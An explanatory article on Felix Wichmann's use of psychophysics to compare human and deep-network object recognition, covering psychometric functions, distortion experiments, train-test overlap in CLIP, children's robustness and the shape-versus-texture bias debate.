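# Felix Wichmann and the use of psychophysics to test how machine vision generalises

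## How psychophysics became a test for neural networks

Felix Wichmann, a vision scientist at the University of Tübingen in Germany, works in psychophysics, the measurement of how perception, as shown in behaviour, depends on the physical properties of a stimulus. Since 2017 he and colleagues including Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and Wieland Brendel have published experiments that apply its methods to deep neural networks, the many-layered learned functions behind modern computer vision. The networks in these experiments assign photographs to categories. When the work began, the best of them scored about as well as people on ordinary pictures, and Wichmann and his colleagues wanted to know whether they would still match people when the pictures were noisy, blurred or faint.

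Gustav Theodor Fechner formalised psychophysics in the 1860s, long before machine vision existed. One of its basic quantities is still the threshold, the lowest level of a stimulus at which an observer reaches a set level of performance. The experimenter varies one physical dimension, such as the contrast of a pattern, in known steps, holds everything else constant and records what the observer does. If the task has right and wrong answers, the observer doesn't need to describe an experience. Hexley, Morimoto and Spitschan (2023) point out in their handbook chapter *Psychophysics* that a computational algorithm can therefore, in principle, serve as an observer too.

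Before he worked on neural networks, Wichmann studied how people see much simpler stimuli. He took his doctorate at Oxford in 1999 with a thesis on contrast discrimination, the ability to tell which of two patterns has more contrast. After a period in Leuven, he spent six years in Bernhard Schölkopf's Empirical Inference Department, a machine-learning group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, then four in Berlin, and he has held his Tübingen chair since 2011, according to the biography on the University of Tübingen's *Neural Information Processing* page. Much of his research concerns early spatial vision, the first stages at which the visual system registers local differences of light and dark. In the standard model, an image passes through channels, each tuned to one orientation and one band of spatial frequencies (how finely light and dark alternate), and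 then through contrast gain control, which reduces each channel's response when contrast is high. Heiko Schütt and Wichmann published a version in 2017 that computes its predictions directly from an image. An experimenter can give a model of that kind the same task and stimuli as a person and compare their scores, and can do the same with a network that labels photographs.

### The psychometric function

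Those scores usually take the form of a psychometric function, which is accuracy plotted against the strength of the signal. It tends to be S-shaped: flat at the bottom where the observer can only guess, flat at the top where the task is easy, and steep in between. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I* (2001), worked out how to fit such curves to data, using the general form

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x)

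Here x is the strength of the signal and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, with one parameter for its position and one for its steepness. The floor, γ, is the chance level. In a forced-choice task, where the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers on every trial, γ is one divided by the number of answers. The lapse rate, λ, is the rate of errors unrelated to the stimulus, such as those made when the observer blinks or stops paying attention. With sixteen answers and an assumed lapse rate of 2%, accuracy would range from 6.25% to 98% and would be about 52% halfway up the curve.

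Wichmann and Hill showed that ignoring lapses can seriously distort a fitted curve. In their example, an observer chooses between two alternatives in blocks of 50 trials. In the block with the strongest signal, the observer is right 49 times running, then blinks, misses the stimulus and guesses wrongly, so accuracy in that block falls from 100% to 98%. If the experimenter has fixed the lapse rate at zero, a single error at such a strong signal is nearly impossible under a steep curve. The fitting procedure therefore has to flatten the whole curve, and the slope drops from 1.045 to 0.560. If the lapse rate can take any value up to 6%, the slope hardly changes, at 1.062. Networks don't blink, so anyone who wants to compare a network's curve with a person's has to keep human lapses rare, or at least know how common they are.

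### Why clear pictures cannot separate two systems

Suppose a person and a network both get 95% of clear photographs right. One may stay accurate until the contrast falls to 5%, while the other's accuracy drops sharply at 30%. Testing them on more clear photographs won't reveal this difference, because at that contrast both are on the flat top of their accuracy curves.

In *Methods and measurements to compare men against machines*, Wichmann, Janssen and colleagues (2017) wrote that computational models of vision had become so accurate that rival models often made nearly the same predictions, and that telling them apart would take more reliable human data. It would also take harder experiments, because a model that resembles people only when both are close to perfect accuracy reveals little about how either does the task. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, from the same group,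 Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) found that the accuracy of the network GoogLeNet and of human observers differed by about one percentage point on noise-free pictures, but by 41 points at a moderate level of noise. If a model's accuracy falls as people's does when the task gets harder, that is strong evidence that the two may be using similar features of the image, though it isn't proof, since two systems can lose accuracy at the same rate while failing on different pictures.

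Weakening the signal also changes the kind of test a network is given. Machine-learning researchers normally train a network on one part of a collection and test it on another. AlexNet, the network that set off the present wave of work in 2012, was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection and then tested on 50,000 others. AlexNet had not processed these photographs before, but they came from the same kind of source, with the same mix of subjects, lighting and framing. This is called in-distribution testing, and the assumption behind it is usually called i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. An out-of-distribution test uses images that differ systematically from those in training (Machine Learning for Science, Tübingen blog, 2022).

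Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, illustrate the difference with confetti at a carnival parade. Someone who has never been in falling confetti can still recognise things through it, and a self-driving car should be able to do the same without having confetti in its training data.

Whether an image is out of distribution depends on the training set. A noisy photograph is out of distribution for a network trained on clean photographs, but not for one trained on that same noise. The line is harder to draw for people because nobody has a record of what an adult has seen. Geirhos and colleagues argued, however, that their observers could never have seen many of the exact distortions used in the experiments.

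### One trial in Tübingen

The tests measure core object recognition, the ability to recognise an object's everyday category in a single glance. People use vision for much more than this, but Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, justify the choice by arguing that the task matters to people and is the one at which networks excel.

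A trial starts with a small square shown for 300 milliseconds in the middle of a grey screen. The square marks where the observer should look, so that the picture will fall on the centre of the retina, where vision is sharpest.

The picture then appears for 200 ms, which allows only one fixation. Earlier research had shown that people can identify objects in ordinary photographs within that time. The networks in the study are feedforward, meaning that information passes through their layers once, from image to answer. The brain also has many connections running back from later areas to earlier ones, and an observer with unlimited time could use them to go over a difficult picture again. Geirhos and colleagues kept the exposure short so that this would not become a serious confound, which is a difference other than the one under study that could explain the result.

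The visual system keeps processing a picture after it disappears, so a patch of random noise fills the same spot for the next 200 ms to interfere with that processing. This mask has a 1/f spectrum, meaning that coarse patterns of light and dark are strong and finer ones progressively weaker, much as in photographs. The group claims only that the mask reduces feedback "as much as psychophysically possible", and they raised its contrast for the second half of the 2018 experiments to make it more effective.

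Sixteen icons then appear for 1,500 ms, and the observer clicks on one. If the observer clicks more than once, the last click counts. Observers are told to guess when unsure, and a trial without a click counts as an error. Wichmann and Geirhos explain that they keep the timing short to get a perceptual response, before the observer has had time to reason about what the picture might be.

The time allowed for a response is short. In another large dataset, with 514,200 trials, people classified small images by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture, and nearly half of their responses took 1,500 ms or more. According to *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), finding the label and moving the mouse plausibly accounts for about a second of such a response. The Tübingen observers could keep up because they had practised. Before each experiment they named all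 the icons, to check that the categories were clear, and then did about ten minutes of practice trials, in which a wrong click produced a low beep and the correct icon lit up. During the experiments they failed to click on only 1.91% of trials. Each trial lasts 2.2 seconds, so a session of 1,280 trials takes 47 minutes without breaks. No observer saw the same photograph twice in an experiment, so they could not answer from memory.

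The experiments took place in a dark chamber because light from a lamp or window adds to the light of the screen and washes out contrast, and the hardest condition of the contrast experiment left the picture with only 1% of its original contrast. A chin rest held the observer's head 123 cm from the monitor, where the picture covered 3 by 3 degrees of the visual field. Leaning in to half that distance would roughly double the picture's size on the retina and make any blur or noise in it twice as coarse. The monitor refreshed 120 times a second, so 200 ms came to exactly 24 frames. The experimenters had also measured the monitor's light, and they set the background to the average grey of the photographs, 41.17 candelas per square metre. They excluded about 5% of the photographs for being far brighter or darker than the rest, because eyes adapted to the average level might see them less well.

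Online testing gives up most of this control. As Hexley and colleagues note, pictures on a participant's own screen have no calibrated size, brightness, colour or timing, although there are partial remedies, such as having people use a credit card to gauge size. Geirhos and colleagues decided against Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for these reasons and because they could not have ensured that participants kept paying attention. The advantage of online testing is that it can reach more people. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), a comparison of people and networks on partly hidden objects, reports data from 165 people recruited on the platform Prolific, after the removal of trials with reaction times far from the participant's own average. Most of the 2018 experiments in Tübingen had five or six observers, all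 of them students, with more than a thousand trials each. This is the traditional design in psychophysics, and it yields a precise curve for each observer but gives little information about how much people in general differ.

### From 1,000 labels to one answer

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of them dog breeds. People who see a German shepherd usually say "dog". Psychologists call such everyday names entry-level categories. A fair comparison between people and networks had to use these names, because the networks were trained to distinguish breeds and would otherwise have won for that reason. Geirhos and colleagues took entry-level names from Microsoft COCO, an image collection organised into 91 such categories. They matched ImageNet labels to these names using WordNet, a database of English that records, for example, that a German shepherd is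 a kind of dog. They kept the sixteen names that were unambiguous and had enough photographs. Five are animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and the other six are chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard.

A network trained on ImageNet still returns 1,000 probabilities for every picture. To turn them into one answer, the experimenters discard the labels that belong to none of the sixteen categories, add up the rest within each category, and choose the category with the largest sum. Suppose a network returns 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10 for three breeds of dog, 0.20 and 0.05 for two kinds of cat, and 0.30 for a studio couch, with the remaining 0.09 spread over other labels. The couch has the highest single probability but is discarded because it belongs to none of the sixteen categories. Dog has a total of 0.36 and cat 0.25, so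 the network's answer is dog.

In the 2017 version of the study, Geirhos and colleagues took the single most probable label among those that belonged to a category, which would have changed the answer to cat with these numbers. Summing is closer to what people do, since a person may be sure that an animal is a dog but unsure of its breed. However, summing favours categories with many labels, so the output of a network that spread its probability evenly over all 1,000 labels would always be classed as dog.

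According to the 2018 paper's contribution statement, Wichmann and Geirhos had the initial idea of comparing people with networks, and all six authors helped design the study and interpret the data. Geirhos and Carlos Medina Temme developed the distortions and ran the human experiments, with input from Schütt and Wichmann. Jonas Rauber trained the networks on distorted images. Geirhos, Medina Temme and Rauber evaluated the results with input from Schütt, Bethge and Wichmann. Geirhos wrote the paper with significant input from the other five, and Bethge and Wichmann were joint senior authors.

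## Recognising objects under distortions not seen in training

In 2018 people were clearly better than networks at recognising objects in degraded pictures. Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 trials in twelve experiments, each testing a different distortion on three to six observers. They gave the same task to GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. People did better on ten of the twelve distortions. Later networks have reversed most of that result, but researchers still use the distortions. The second half of the study also raised the question of whether a network can recognise objects under a distortion it hasn't trained on, which is harder to answer now that training sets are larger.

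### Where people and networks parted

Networks did about as well as people when only the colour changed. Turning a photograph grey, or replacing each colour with its opposite at the same brightness, made little difference to either. People did slightly better when the contrast fell, when every picture had the same balance of coarse and fine detail (power equalisation), and when the waves of light and dark that make up a picture shifted by random amounts (phase noise). Their advantage was larger for random noise, blur, pictures showing only fine detail, rotation, and three experiments with eidolons. An eidolon is a picture that software has disarranged. One setting controls how strongly the picture is disarranged, and another controls whether small patches stay intact when the overall arrangement is lost.

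In the noise experiment, each photograph was first converted to greyscale and its contrast reduced by 70%, which confined its pixels to values between 0.35 and 0.65 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). The software then added a random number between −w and w to every pixel. The sum always stays on the scale when w is 0.35 or less. At the highest noise level, w = 0.9, 44.4% of the pixels became pure black or white. The networks still did worse than the human observers, even though the photographs came from ImageNet's training set and the networks had already trained on the clean originals, which should have helped them.

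The networks' answers also collapsed into a few categories. Every category came up equally often in the test, and people spread their answers fairly evenly over all sixteen even when the signal was weak. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost everything a bottle. Under phase noise it favoured dogs and birds. Geirhos and colleagues measured this bias with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

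where pᵢ is the share of answers that go to category i. Sixteen equally frequent answers give four bits, the maximum, and one answer repeated throughout gives zero. An observer who answers "bottle" nine times in ten and spreads the rest evenly scores about 0.86 bits. Entropy doesn't measure correctness: someone who clicks at random also gets close to four bits.

Some of the difference may come from how people and networks guess. A person who is unsure which of the sixteen icons to choose will tend to vary their guesses. The experimenters took each network's most probable category as its answer, however small its margin. When they instead flattened a network's probabilities and drew its answer at random from them, entropy rose but accuracy fell sharply. The frequency of each category in the training data could not fully explain which categories the networks chose most often, and these changed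 from one distortion to the next.

### Training on the distortions themselves

To test whether this kind of network was simply unable to handle distorted images, the group trained new networks from scratch on distorted photographs. Each was a ResNet-50 with sixteen outputs instead of 1,000, trained only on photographs in the sixteen categories, about a fifth of ImageNet. Eidolons take too long to compute for training on this scale, so the group left them out and added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

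Networks that trained on a single distortion beat people on it by a wide margin. An ordinary architecture with ordinary training could therefore handle pictures that people find very hard. On other distortions the same training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes did harm. A network that had mastered salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, and the reverse was also true, although the two look much alike to a human eye. (The study had only informal human comparisons for salt-and-pepper noise.)

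Broader training didn't solve this. Two more networks were each trained on every kind of picture in the set except one of the two kinds of noise. Both reached high accuracy on all eight kinds they had trained on, but scored only about 11 to 14% on the noise left out. Chance was 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

The experiment shows that a network can learn many distortions without becoming resistant to noise in general. This matters for data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of photographs to a training set, because nobody can train on every distortion a camera might meet. The experiment covered one architecture, a modest training set and a short list of alterations, so it doesn't show that the benefits of augmentation never carry over to new distortions. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that augmentation alone "may be insufficient", and limited their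 firmer conclusion to "our setting".

### Fifty-two networks and much more data

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 52 networks, 90 observers and 85,120 trials, using 17 datasets. Twelve of these used the 2018 distortions. The group collected new human data for them because it wanted to compare answers picture by picture, and the earlier observers had each seen different photographs. The other five consisted of sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People again saw each picture for 200 ms, and might have done better with more time.

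Twenty-four of the networks were standard ones trained on ImageNet. The rest differed in their training goal, architecture or amount of training data. Changing the goal alone did little to improve generalisation. Eight self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels, mostly generalised as poorly as the standard ones. Adversarial training, which protects a network against tiny changes designed to fool it, made networks more vulnerable to random distortions, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy.

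Three of the self-supervised networks, all variants of SimCLR, did much better than the rest on uniform noise. They had trained on images with random crops, altered colours and blur, but not with that noise. Standard networks trained with the same alterations improved in the same way. The benefits of augmentation can evidently extend to a new distortion, although in 2018 they did not extend from one kind of noise to a similar one.

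The size of the training set had the largest effect. Vision transformers, a newer architecture, did better than standard networks trained on the same data, but standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures overtook a small transformer trained on about one million. The best transformer, trained on 14 million pictures, passed the human average over the 17 datasets. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million, passed it by a wide margin. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million web pictures with their captions, came close to human accuracy. Better labels didn't seem to explain CLIP's success. When the group used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a standard network on the result, the network was no more robust than one trained on the original labels.

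People were still more accurate than the networks on five datasets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blur. Blur was the only one of the twelve 2018 distortions on which people stayed ahead. The networks compared less favourably with people on the study's measures of shape bias and error consistency than they did on accuracy.

### When the training data already contain the test

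If a network is trained on much of the web, its training data may include noisy images, blurred images and sketches. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that this makes it less clear which pictures are unfamiliar to the network. They thought CLIP's training data was unlikely to include many eidolons, but likely to include greyscale and low-contrast photographs.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, including Bethge and Brendel, examined the overlap between CLIP's training and test pictures in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They used LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web pictures on which researchers can train their own versions of CLIP. The collection contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in a standard sketch test, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet. CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches without a close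 counterpart in the collection and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

The group then took a version of the collection with about 200 million pictures and removed the 8.3 million that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet picture did. CLIP, retrained from scratch on the remaining pictures, scored 44.78% on the sketches, down from 50.21%. Earlier results suggest that an ImageNet-trained network with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%. Close copies therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

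However, the group had removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog but left sketches of other things in place, so CLIP could still learn what sketches in general look like. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from sketches, paintings and other renditions. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the 2023 training set after its pruning, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions when it was trained only on 57 million pictures that the classifier accepted as photographs. The two studies suggest that CLIP benefits a great deal from having trained on the style of a test picture, but doesn't need to have trained on that particular picture.

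In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) made a similar case about noise and blur. They easily found pictures in the LAION collection that resembled the distortions in a widely used robustness test. They then designed six stranger distortions that the web was unlikely to contain. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, one redraws it in short vertical strokes, and one displaces parts of it and separates their colours, like a glitch on a screen. The other three cover it with stickers, cover it with geometric shapes, or lighten and darken alternate squares. Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials in Wichmann's laboratory, this time with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture.

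The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over five strengths of each distortion. "Best person" and "best network" are the highest human and network scores in each row, except that the overall human figure is the average of the best individual scores on the six distortions.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | Best network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 53.6 |
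| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| Glitch | 71.0 | 78.7 | 65.1 | 78.2 |
| Light and dark squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 53.4 |
| Overall | 47.0 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 67.5 |

A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9% overall, so the progress since 2018 extends to distortions that today's networks have probably not seen in training. Most of the networks' lead over people comes from the last three distortions. At their strongest, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that networks that still answer correctly are using the remaining background. Such answers count towards robustness, but they are weak evidence that the network can recognise the object.

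### Vision-language models

GPT-4o is a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words. Its score fell between the average and the best human scores, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 50.2%. Both models are now several generations old. More recent studies have tested other vision-language models on noisy and blurred images, though usually with different tasks.

Heavy blur remains a problem for some models. The four open models in *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) were more than 92% accurate on clean inputs, but their accuracy declined gradually under moderate blur and broke down under heavy blur. Noise had less effect in *Geometric Parrots* (2026), changing the accuracy of ten remotely run models far less than the models differed from one another. That test involved spatial and physical reasoning, so it may be weak evidence of how well models recognise noisy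 objects.

A small loss of accuracy can also be misleading. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on three models that answered questions about increasingly blurred pictures from twelve benchmarks. Many answers stayed the same even after the outlines of objects had become indistinguishable. Under the strongest blur, LLaVA-7B's accuracy fell by 12.4 percentage points and Qwen-7B's by 28.4, but LLaVA-7B also kept more of its original answers, so it may have relied less on the picture. The Tübingen task gives models less opportunity to answer without using the picture, because the sixteen possible answers are the same on every trial and the wording gives no clue.

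People and models are also close when they have to name the distortion instead of the object. In *DistortBench* (2026), where chance was 25%, the best model got 61.9% right, the average person 60.2% and a majority vote among people 65.7%.

Humans have therefore lost the broad lead they had in 2018, at least in accuracy. The main unsettled case is heavy blur. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) tested 31 models on 14 of the 2021 datasets, including blur, but its vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP. Finding out whether people still lead on blur would require testing the newest conversational models on the same images.

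### How much children have seen

If networks needed millions of extra pictures to match people, people might owe their robustness to years of looking. Young children should then have much more trouble with distorted pictures than adults do. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. The two experiments on distortion used pictures that had salt-and-pepper noise or were eidolons. The experimenters told the children that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures, or left them out in the rain. Each picture appeared for 300 ms, and the children then pointed to an icon on a printed sheet, with no time limit.

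Children aged four to six made more errors than adults even on undistorted pictures, partly because they didn't know some of the categories well. They recognised 36% of the clocks, for example, while adults recognised 97%. But relative to their own accuracy on undistorted pictures, they lost about as much accuracy as adults did with noise, and only slightly more than adults did with the eidolon distortion. They also did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet.

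Huber and colleagues then estimated how many pictures the children had seen in their lives. Their highest estimate, which counts every fixation (a brief pause of the eyes) as a new picture, is about 779 million for the group aged 13 to 15. SWAG, a network with similar robustness, had processed 7.2 billion pictures in training, counting repeats. The ratio depends heavily on how pictures are counted, and by one method a network called BiT-M needed no more pictures than a child of six or seven.

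The study's comparison with networks has other weaknesses. It used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which favours people. A child's visual experience also differs from a collection of unrelated photographs, because a child sees the same few objects repeatedly from changing angles. Even so, robustness appears so early that people are unlikely to acquire it merely by seeing many distorted pictures.

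### Learning new categories

People and networks have very different experience before they take such a test. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, tried to reduce that difference by teaching adults and networks to recognise unfamiliar objects. They used software that imitates biological growth and evolution to generate three families of three-dimensional objects, named Lauz, Puns and Eulf. Twelve adults learned to sort the objects into these families from 36 training pictures. They went through the set six times, with feedback after each answer, and after each round took a test on 51 new pictures without feedback. Six networks, already trained on ImageNet as a rough substitute for an adult's visual experience, went through the same procedure.

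The comparison included only the seven of twelve people who met the researchers' strict criteria for having started without prior knowledge and then learned the categories. They got 75.35% of the final test right. At their best, the three older networks averaged 74.64% and the three newer ones 83.13%. The gain in test accuracy per training picture was also similar for people and networks. This is evidence against the common belief that people need far fewer examples, but only for learning a new category on top of existing visual knowledge. The networks had already learned from more than a million photographs. Leaving out people who didn't clearly learn probably raised the human average.

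People and networks differed in how soon their learning carried over to new pictures. Huber and colleagues measured this "generalisation lag" by subtracting test accuracy from training accuracy and averaging the difference over the rounds in which learning took place. The lag was 0.002 (0.2 percentage points) for people and between 0.048 and 0.256 for the networks. They concluded that networks first learn features specific to the training pictures and only later learn features that apply more widely, while people learn the general features from the start.

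Poor memory could explain part of this result. A learner has to remember something about the particular training pictures to do better on them than on new ones, and people who see 36 pictures of similar objects for 300 ms each may remember very little. Giving people more time to study the training pictures would help to separate the two explanations. If their training accuracy then rose well above their test accuracy, the small gap in the original experiment would be partly due to poor memory.

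## How equal scores can hide different strategies

Two observers can recognise the same share of pictures using different information. Wichmann worked on this problem in human vision before he turned to networks. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot showed in 1996 that people can tell very quickly whether a photograph of a natural scene contains an animal, but it was unclear which features people used. Torralba and Oliva suggested in 2003 that a simple statistic based on the power spectrum might be enough to predict whether an object was present. The power spectrum records how strongly light and dark vary at each spatial frequency and orientation, but not where in the picture. An observer who relied on it could detect an animal without finding its head or legs.

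Photographs with animals differ in their amplitude spectra (the square root of the power spectrum) from photographs without them. In *Classification of natural scenes* (2006), Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner used a simple linear classifier to sort 11,000 photographs by amplitude spectrum alone. They then gave 400 photographs the same amplitude spectrum. The classifier fell to chance because it had no other information to use. People did only slightly worse than before, and they still did best on the photographs that had been easy with their original spectra.

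In *Animal detection in natural scenes*, Wichmann (2010) concluded that people almost certainly don't use a photograph's power spectrum to detect animals, even though it correlates with how easily they detect them. Photographers probably cause this correlation. In most animal pictures in commercial stock libraries, they seem to set the animal apart from its background, for instance by leaving the background out of focus. This changes the spectrum and may also help people spot the animal.

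### Rules that pass the standard test

The classifier's rule worked on stock photographs, but it might fail on pictures by people with other habits. In *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (2020), Geirhos, Wichmann and five colleagues used the term "shortcut" for such a rule, one that works on standard test data but fails when conditions change.

A network might learn to detect animals from a library of stock photos. If it merely memorises its training pictures, it will fail on new pictures from the same library, so an ordinary in-distribution test will expose this overfitting. If it instead answers "animal" whenever the background is blurred, it will do well on new pictures from the library, which have the same blurred backgrounds. But it will miss a dog in a phone snapshot with a sharp background, and it will report an animal in a photo of a vase against a blurred one. A network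 that relies on heads, legs and bodies would do well on both the library and the snapshots. The in-distribution test can't distinguish this network from the one that relies on blur, so Geirhos and his colleagues considered out-of-distribution tests necessary for any reliable conclusion about strategy.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Brendel and Bethge showed that networks can solve much of ImageNet without using overall shape. They built networks that can use only small patches of a picture and can't relate distant parts to each other. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the right ImageNet label among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. This gave researchers reason to doubt that networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, as many had assumed. Networks could instead use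 surface texture as a shortcut.

An obvious test is to remove the texture. On black silhouettes, people averaged 75% correct and a set of sixteen networks averaged 54%. However, silhouettes are also out of distribution for these networks, so the missing texture may not explain their lower score. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) acknowledged this confound in their own silhouette and edge experiments, so they used cue-conflict images, in which the shape and texture come from different categories.

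The group started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. An animal's texture was usually a patch of its skin or fur, while a manufactured object's was often a picture filled with copies of it, such as rows of bottles. The four networks in the main comparison had classified all of these originals correctly. The group then produced 1,280 cue-conflict images using style transfer, an algorithm that gives one picture the local patterns of another while keeping the first picture's layout. Ten people classified these images under the usual laboratory conditions, after being told that there was no right or wrong answer.

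Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match one of the two categories in the image:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias counts only shape and texture answers, so an observer who chooses the shape category 600 times, the texture category 200 times and some other category 480 times has a shape bias of 600/800, or 75%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Given a picture of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave its highest probability, 63.9%, to the label "Indian elephant".

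To find out whether the architecture or the training pictures produced this bias, Geirhos and colleagues made a new version of ImageNet. They used software to replace the texture of each photograph with the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. The style transfer method differed from the one used to make the test images, so that a network couldn't do well on the test just by getting used to one method. A ResNet-50 trained on the new pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The network limited to 9-by-9 patches reached only 10.0% accuracy when it was trained and tested on them, which confirms that small patches were no longer enough to identify the object.

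The stylised training also made ResNet-50 more accurate under all the distortions from the 2018 experiments except blur, although it had trained on none of them. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that relying on shape makes recognition robust, and that this may explain why people cope so well with distortion. But the stylised pictures also exposed the network to a much greater variety of colours and surfaces, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shape bias or the variety made the network robust.

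### Data, augmentation or architecture

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a Columbia University neuroscientist not involved in the study, said in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that the finding was changing how researchers understood visual recognition in standard networks. In the 2021 comparison of 52 networks, CLIP and the adversarially trained networks had a more human-like shape bias than earlier networks, according to Wichmann and Geirhos, but still relied on texture substantially more than people did. Newer networks have moved further towards shape.

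Researchers disagree about why the bias arises. Geirhos and colleagues blamed the ImageNet photographs, since the same architecture could learn either strategy. Wichmann and Geirhos also credit later work with identifying data augmentation as an important influence. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), by Hermann and colleagues, examined this influence. Augmentation could plausibly reduce texture bias because changing a photograph's colours or adding noise makes surface texture a less reliable guide but leaves outlines largely intact. If so, two networks trained on the same photographs could differ in shape bias because the software altered the photographs differently during training.

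Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that the architecture of convolutional networks will keep them biased towards texture, whatever their data or augmentation, unless their designers add ways of relating distant parts of the picture. These networks, which include all four in the 2018 comparison, apply small filters across the whole picture. The stylised ResNet-50 is strong evidence against Kayyam's claim if a high shape bias is enough to show that a network uses shape. The evidence is weaker if "shape" means the overall arrangement of an object, because a network might identify a cat in a cue-conflict image from a short piece of outline, such as an ear.

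### What shape bias leaves out

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) provided independent evidence for that possibility in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They found that networks could use local pieces of contour but did not use global shape. Their tests included silhouettes, outlines, glass figurines and objects filled with the texture of something else.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the 2018 conclusion more directly. They suppressed particular cues and measured how much recognition declined, rather than setting cues against each other. In this test, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, and newer architectures relied on it less.

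This seems to contradict the cue-conflict result, but part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. If a network answers "bottle" when a cat is covered in tiny bottles, the answer is counted as texture, though the network may have recognised the shape of one bottle. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that textures can contain small shapes. Both studies are compatible with the view that these networks make too little use of an object's overall form, but the newer study casts doubt on the claim that they use texture instead.

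Shape bias also compares shape with texture without measuring how well an observer uses either. An observer who gives 800 shape answers and 200 texture answers to the 1,280 images has a shape bias of 80%, but so does one who gives 64 shape answers and 16 texture answers and matches neither category on the other 1,200. Geirhos and colleagues plotted the share of answers that matched either category beside the bias, which helps to reveal such cases.

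*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) proposes an absolute measure instead, the Configural Shape Score. It uses pairs of pictures with the same local texture but differently arranged parts, so that each picture shows a different object. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, which it can't do from the shared texture. The study tested 86 networks.

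Voss's *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested each kind of information separately in a study published in *iScience* on 17 September 2026. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. Some pictures became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur with no visible outline. Another set filled each picture with many small copies of an object, which preserved its inner details but destroyed the large outline. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that no network reproduced the human pattern across all these conditions, and that networks consistently did worse than people when they had only the silhouette.

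With so many networks tested, the weakness is unlikely to be a quirk of one design. But the objection that Geirhos and colleagues raised in 2018 still applies to the silhouettes, since a solid black object looks unlike most photographs. A survey of existing networks also can't show what different training would achieve, so it can't establish Voss's claim that the gap is structural and that more data wouldn't close it. Silhouettes also leave out some of the information that people use to see shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that inner contours, shading and shadows convey shape too, especially from unusual viewpoints.

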